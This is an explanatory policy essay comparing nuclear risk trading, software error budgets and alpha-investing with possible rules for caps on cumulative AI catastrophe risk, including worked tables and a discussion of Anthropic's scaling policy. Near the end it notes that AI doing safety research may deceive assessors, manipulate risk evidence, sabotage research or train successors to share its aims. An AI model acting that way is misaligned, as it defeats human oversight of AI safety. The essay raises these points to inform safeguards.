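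The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's nuclear power plants, issued the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174 in January 2018. The guide explains how an operator can use risk estimates to justify a change to its licence, such as testing certain valves less often. The main measure is core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that an accident damages the reactor's core.

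A change to a nuclear plant that clearly lowers the estimated frequency of core damage passes that part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review. If a change raises the frequency by less than one in a million a year, the Commission will usually consider the request without asking for the plant's total. For an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000, the operator has to show that the total is below one in 10,000. The Commission would not normally consider a larger increase. It applies the same scheme to large early releases of radioactive material, with every number ten times smaller.

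Operators may also combine changes that raise risk with changes that lower it. For example, the operator of a plant with a core damage frequency of 50 in a million a year might want to relax a testing schedule, which would add 15 in a million. That increase is too large by itself. If the operator also improves the backup power for the same safety system, which lowers the frequency by 12 in a million, the net increase is 3 in a million and the new total is 53 in a million, so the Commission could consider the request.

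The Commission requires the operator to estimate the effect of each change in a bundle separately, and the changes should normally be related. The bundle should not increase the risk from the accident sequences that already contribute most to the plant's total. An operator may not accept more risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in return for less risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. The Commission probably wants to prevent operators from trading a measurable risk for an improvement that exists mainly in calculations. If the operator later alters one part of an approved bundle, it has to show that the rest is still acceptable. It also has to monitor the equipment after making the changes, and the Commission expects it to introduce them slowly when the estimates are uncertain.

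Although a melted core is not recoverable, the Commission can soundly let operators trade a safety improvement for a relaxation, because it limits a yearly rate, which can fall, and both changes apply to the same future years. The improvement is in place when the relaxation begins, so the plant never runs the higher risk that the relaxation alone would have caused.

The guide provides no way to make up for risk that a plant has already run. A plant that operated for ten years at a frequency of two in 10,000 a year has added 0.002 to its cumulative hazard. A repair that then halves the frequency gives the operator more room under the yearly limit, but it reduces risk only from the eleventh year onwards and leaves the 0.002 unchanged.

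An AI regulator could copy this system for a monthly cap on risk. A company that made its deployed models safer could use part of the reduction in risk to offset the risk of a stronger model, provided that the reduction came first and applied to the same kind of catastrophe. This would not help a company that had exceeded a cap on cumulative risk, because its total would keep rising, though more slowly.

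### Error budgets that refill with time

Companies that run online services usually set a reliability target below 100 percent and call the permitted shortfall the error budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template from Google, describes a service that receives a million requests in four weeks and aims to answer 99.9 percent of them correctly, which gives it a budget of 1,000 errors. If the service exceeds its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team stops releasing changes, except for security fixes and the most urgent repairs, until the service is back within its target. Thurgood attributes roughly 70 percent of outages to changes, so a freeze prevents many new errors while the old ones drop out of the four-week window.

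An overspent error budget recovers as time passes, and the choice of window affects how long a team must wait. *Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) recommends a rolling 30-day window over a calendar month because it treats teams alike whenever they overspend. With a calendar month, a team that overspends on the first day could have its releases frozen for the rest of the month, while a team that overspends on the 28th may hardly notice, because its next release falls in the new month anyway. In the paper's example, a team that is 20 minutes over budget can release again after two days, when two old outages of 15 and five minutes leave the rolling window. Hilton and colleagues would usually wait a little longer, until a fifth of the budget is free.

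As an exception, a product team may hold a "silver bullet", a right to release one critical feature during a freeze. The company should make this right scarce and burdensome to use, and should investigate each use as a failure.

It is safe to drop old errors from an error budget for two reasons. First, a failed request does little lasting harm, since the user can try again and next month's users never know about it. Second, the budget counts failures that really happened. A reckless release that happens to work uses none of the budget, which is tolerable because if reckless releases continue, some will eventually fail and be counted.

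An existential catastrophe could happen only once, so an AI allowance has to count risk whether or not anything goes wrong. A month without incident is therefore no reason to restore the allowance. Error budgets could still suit smaller AI failures, such as an agent deleting files that the customer can restore. The AI Futures Project would like regulators to set several thresholds, ranging from lesser catastrophes to extinction, and the allowances for these need not all refill in the same way.

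If developers keep writing features during a software freeze, the changes pile up, and Hilton and colleagues expect an unusual number of failures in the week after a freeze over Black Friday or New Year. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about international agreements that leave a lot of computing power idle, because AI could advance extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. An AI developer that spent its suspension preparing the next three models would face a burst of step hazard, the danger of moving to stronger systems, when it resumed. Thurgood says the purpose of a software freeze is to let the team work only on reliability, and a suspension for AI would need the same purpose.

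### Alpha-investing, where discoveries earn more errors

A company testing hundreds of changes to its website will sometimes conclude that a useless change works, which statisticians call a false discovery. The level of a test is the chance that it produces a false discovery when the change does nothing, so 100 tests of useless changes at a level of 5 percent will produce about five false discoveries.

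The strictest remedy is alpha-spending, in which the company divides a total error allowance of, say, 0.05 among all the tests it will ever run. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery at or below 5 percent. After enough tests, however, almost nothing is left for the next one, and the company misses real improvements.

*α‐investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008) proposed a budget that grows with each discovery. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the company might begin with a "wealth" of 0.05 and stake 0.01 of it on the first test, which allows a significance level of just under 1 percent. If the test finds nothing, the wealth falls to 0.04. If it finds something, the company gets the stake back with a bonus of 0.05, and the wealth rises to 0.10, which leaves more room for mistakes in later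 tests.

Unlike alpha-spending, the method limits the expected number of false discoveries to 5 percent of one more than the expected number of all discoveries. If the company expects 99 discoveries, it can expect up to five of them to be false, and at five the chance that at least one is false is around 99 percent. This is acceptable for website changes, because 94 real improvements easily outweigh five useless ones, and a later test can correct a mistake. Restoring the allowance is sound here because people care about the ratio of errors to successes.

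Ninety-nine safe models would not make up for one that ended humanity, so a lifetime allowance has to work like alpha-spending, in which the total is fixed and good results do not restore what has been spent.

Ramdas and colleagues found problems with earned budgets even in ordinary statistics. One is "piggybacking", in which wealth earned long ago allows a run of bad decisions. After ten early discoveries, the company could have a wealth of 0.55, enough to run one test at a significance level of about 35 percent if it staked everything. An AI developer could likewise use credit from years of safe, weak models on one dangerous, strong model. The opposite problem is "alpha-death", in which the company has so little wealth left that it can never make another discovery. Ramdas and colleagues propose a decaying memory, which gives recent results more weight than old ones and lets a tester abstain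 for a while and then start again. Like error budgets, this remedy depends on old errors counting less as they age.

### Six rules applied to one programme

Each rule for restoring an AI allowance would let the same programme run a different amount of further risk. The programme with a 10 percent lifetime allowance ran a 6 percent risk in each of its first two years, for a total of 11.6 percent. Suppose it has since cut its hazard tenfold, to about 0.6 percent a year. In cumulative hazard, it has used 0.124 against an allowance of 0.105. The table shows how much more risk it could run under each rule. The re-estimation row assumes that the true risk was 3 percent a year, the latent exposure row assumes that a third of the risk counted against the allowance was for danger still to come, and the last row assumes that the authority grants 2 percent.

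| Rule | Further risk permitted | Total if the programme uses it all | How long it lasts at the reduced hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restoration | None | 11.6% | No time |
| Reset after a period of survival | 10% | 20.5% | 17 years |
| Re-estimation only | 4.3% | 10% | 14.6 years |
| Credit for removing latent exposure | 2.3% | 10% | 3.7 years |
| Safety gains banked before any spending | 8.9%, had it made the tenfold cut before starting | 10% | 15 years |
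| New allowance by public decision | 2% | 13.4% | 3.3 years |

Under a rule of no restoration, the programme has to switch off even its improved systems, since they still carry a risk of 0.6 percent a year. People who think nobody should impose more than a fixed risk on others without their consent would favour this rule. So would a regulator that expects heavy lobbying, because the rule leaves nothing to negotiate. The drawback is that the programme may have to stop when it is close to curing a major disease, at a risk far below what it used to run. The rule also gives a developer that has just passed its limit no reason to limit the overshoot, unless the regulator can shut it down at once.

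A reset has the widest appeal among developers and their investors, and anyone who counts only future danger could accept it once. But it ignores the tenfold improvement in safety, so a programme that had changed nothing would receive the same fresh 10 percent and use it up in 20 months. A rolling window, borrowed from software, does respond to the improvement. If the regulator limited risk to 10 percent in any two years, the dangerous early months would drop out of the window one by one, and four months of safer operation would bring the programme back under its limit. But a programme that always filled the window would have a 65 percent risk over 20 years.

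Re-estimation changes the account only if the earlier estimates were wrong. If the true risk was 3 percent a year, the remaining 4.3 percent lasts 14.6 years, because the correction also halves the estimate of the present hazard. A regulator that wants "10 percent" to keep meaning 10 percent would favour this rule, as would a developer that believes assessors overestimated its risk. The review could also show that the true risk was 8 percent a year, which would bring the total to 15.4 percent. The tenfold cut restores none of the allowance by itself, so a programme whose early risk estimates were accurate stays over its limit.

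Credit for latent exposure brings the programme's total down to 7.9 percent if the programme removes all of the danger still to come. The rule rewards developers for finding stolen copies and repairing hidden flaws, which they might otherwise neglect. Developers would also want assessors to classify as much of the charge as possible as latent. If assessors classified half of it as latent instead of a third, the possible refund would be 50 percent larger, with no change in the danger.

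It is too late for this programme to make its safety gains in advance. Had it cut its hazard tenfold before its first year, two years of operation would have used only 1.2 percent. A regulator could still apply the rule from now on by releasing the allowance for each stronger model only after the developer had shown the safety gains meant to cover it, much as a nuclear operator puts its improvement in place before relaxing a requirement. Gan's plan also puts learning before developing. The public gains most from this rule. A developer with a comfortable lead can accept the wait, but developers that are behind would object to it.

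A public decision raises the limit openly. The authority would have to state that the limit was 10 percent, that the programme ran a risk of 11.6 percent, and that the risk may now rise to 13.4 percent. It could weigh the benefits, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does when it expects a change's benefits to be in proportion to the risk it adds. The AI Futures Project would similarly let the government adjust its risk threshold, relaxing it if China sped up and reciprocating if China adopted similar rules.

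This rule suits those who think a worthwhile project should not stop because of what its managers did two years ago. It could amount to a reset if the authority grants every request, so it is worth copying the conditions on a silver bullet, which keep exceptions few and require an investigation each time. The programme that overran has no special claim to the new allowance. If society is willing to accept another 2 percent risk for the sake of medical research, a developer that stayed within its limit may be a better choice.

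The rules can be combined. If re-estimation halved the programme's charge and the programme then removed the latent third of the remainder, it would have 6.3 percent to use, still within the original 10 percent. Re-estimation and latent credit keep the account accurate, and banking changes the order of the work. The reset is the only one of the six rules that lets total risk exceed the limit without anyone deciding to allow it.

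### What a developer expects to get back

Restoration rules affect developers before they reach their limits. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability q that the regulator will restore a share r of any allowance it spends. It can then expect each unit of risk to reduce its allowance by a net 1 − qr units on average, or 0.6 units if q is 0.5 and r is 0.8.

Suppose also that losing 0.01 of allowance would cost the developer $1 billion in projects it could no longer carry out. A new model that would add 0.01 of hazard and earn $700 million is then not worth launching. But if the developer expects to pay only 60% of that cost, or $600 million, it launches the model, and the public bears the full 0.01 of added hazard.

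The developer can also spend what it gets back. If 40 percent of each unit returns on average, one unit of allowance supports 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + ... = 1.67 units of risk. The 10 percent allowance would then support a total risk of about 16 percent. If the developer were certain of recovering 80 percent each time, one unit would support five units of risk, and the total would be 41 percent.

These calculations assume that the risk charged to a developer's account falls while the actual danger stays the same, as happens under a reset. When a developer recovers a stolen model, both fall, so its gain comes with a real reduction in danger for everyone else. Fair re-estimation does not lower the expected charge for taking risks either. If the original charge was an unbiased estimate, reviews will not change it on average, however much risk the developer runs. But the developer can expect a refund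 if it can choose when reviews happen or which evidence the reviewers see.

Executives might treat risk as a bookkeeping entry even though they would die in the catastrophe too. Their own survival gives them a reason for care that a factory owner emitting carbon dioxide lacks, but if that reason were enough, nobody would need an allowance. Executives also receive a large part of the gains, and they may believe that the assessors' figures are too high.

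A regulator that could not rule out restoration might count overruns at a higher rate. To bring a price of 0.6 back to 1, it would have to count each unit of risk as 1.67 units. Proposals for carbon removal obligations use interest for the same purpose. But the regulator doesn't know q, which depends on what developers think it will do under pressure. Even if it announces that it will never grant a reset, it may face a safer programme, a promising drug and an impatient government two years later. Developers can foresee this, which lowers the price whatever the written rule.

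Fixed periods make the problem worse near the end of each period. If every allowance renewed on 1 January, a developer with 3 percent unused in December would lose nothing by using it, like the software team that overspends on the 28th of the month.

### Promised safety research

A developer might also take more risk now because it expects stronger AI to do the safety research later. This resembles a climate plan that allows emissions now and counts on carbon removal later. Both risk mitigation deterrence, in which the promise of a later fix reduces the effort people make now.

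A serious defence of such plans is that stronger models may be much better researchers. Gan's paper on risk ceilings cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan calls this a reason for optimism, "but not a number a regulator can rely on". The AI Futures Project also thinks extra time is most valuable late in the process, when AI can help with both safety research and governance. However, it does not recommend running up risk in the meantime, and its monthly cap would prevent that.

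The other defence is that rivals may not wait. The AI Futures Project puts the United States four to eight months ahead of China in raw capability. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American models and methods. Competition therefore limits how long the United States can spend on safety work first, but this estimate leaves roughly a year. The defence is weaker for competition between American companies, since one regulator could make all of them wait.

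An example with illustrative figures shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that developing advanced AI with no safety work carries a cumulative hazard of 0.30, a third of which arises before AI is good enough to help. A year of safety work with today's models would halve the hazard both before and after that point. AI help, if it arrives, would cut the remaining two thirds tenfold.

| Plan | Total risk if AI help arrives | Total risk if it does not |
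|---|---|---|
| A year of safety work, then development | 5.8% | 13.9% |
| Development at once, relying on AI help | 11.3% | 25.9% |

Doing the safety work first is better in both columns, by 5.5 and 12 percentage points. The case for going ahead at once therefore depends on one of two claims. The first is that today's models are poor at safety research. If the year of work reduced the hazard by only a tenth, the gain would be just one or two points. The second is that the delay would let a more careless rival take the lead, adding more risk than the work removes. Either claim could be true, but nobody has good measurements for either.

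Unlike carbon removal, later safety research cannot undo risk already incurred. Even if AI help removed all the remaining hazard, the second plan would still carry a total risk of 9.5 percent from the first third of development.

Relying on AI is also circular, because developers would use AI systems to judge whether AI systems are safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, advises the whole industry that once AI can automate research, it may produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and also be good at deception. Developers should then consider that AI may have manipulated much of the key evidence.

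As a safeguard, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months, for AI research. This would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Unless the rule made an exception for safety researchers, it would also deny them the newest models and undo part of the benefit the plan relies on. The plan needs a model that is strong enough to make safety research much faster but weak enough, or well enough understood, to trust with the work.

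The AI Futures Project admits that a monthly risk cap encourages companies to keep near-term risk low but may do little for safety research that takes years to produce benefits. Restoring part of a company's allowance in return for such research would fill the gap, but the reward would be permission to run more risk. The group also proposes a more direct method, requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and publish the results. The share would start at about 5 percent and rise to perhaps 25. Companies would have to do the research whether or not they had any allowance left, just as separate climate targets keep promised removal from replacing emission cuts.

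### How Anthropic's policy treats a pause

Anthropic's framework shows how a real company has handled stopping and resuming. The first version, from 2023, defined levels of model capability and the safeguards each one required. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The implied condition for resuming was that the safeguards had caught up. Under that condition, the programme in the running example could have resumed as soon as its systems were safe enough, however much risk it had already taken.

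Anthropic revised the policy several times and then rewrote it in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, because if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to follow them where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic 2026, log of changes).

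That leaves both pausing and resuming to the company's own judgement. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, acknowledges that some people will be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". The post adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the company had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. So the earlier pause was less binding than some developers and outsiders had thought. In the terms used above, q was never zero, because the company that would have to pause could also change the rule.

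A small case from 2024 shows how this can happen with good intentions. Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed better testing, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. But Anthropic both missed the limit and chose the new one, and a public decision on a risk allowance would have to avoid that arrangement.

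The current policy also requires Risk Reports, which describe how safe Anthropic's models are at the time of publication and whether their benefits justify the risks. Anthropic aims to have credible outsiders review the reports. Each report measures present danger, as a reactor's core damage frequency does. To apply a lifetime allowance, a regulator would have to keep a running total of the danger from every period, including those before Anthropic's safeguards improved.
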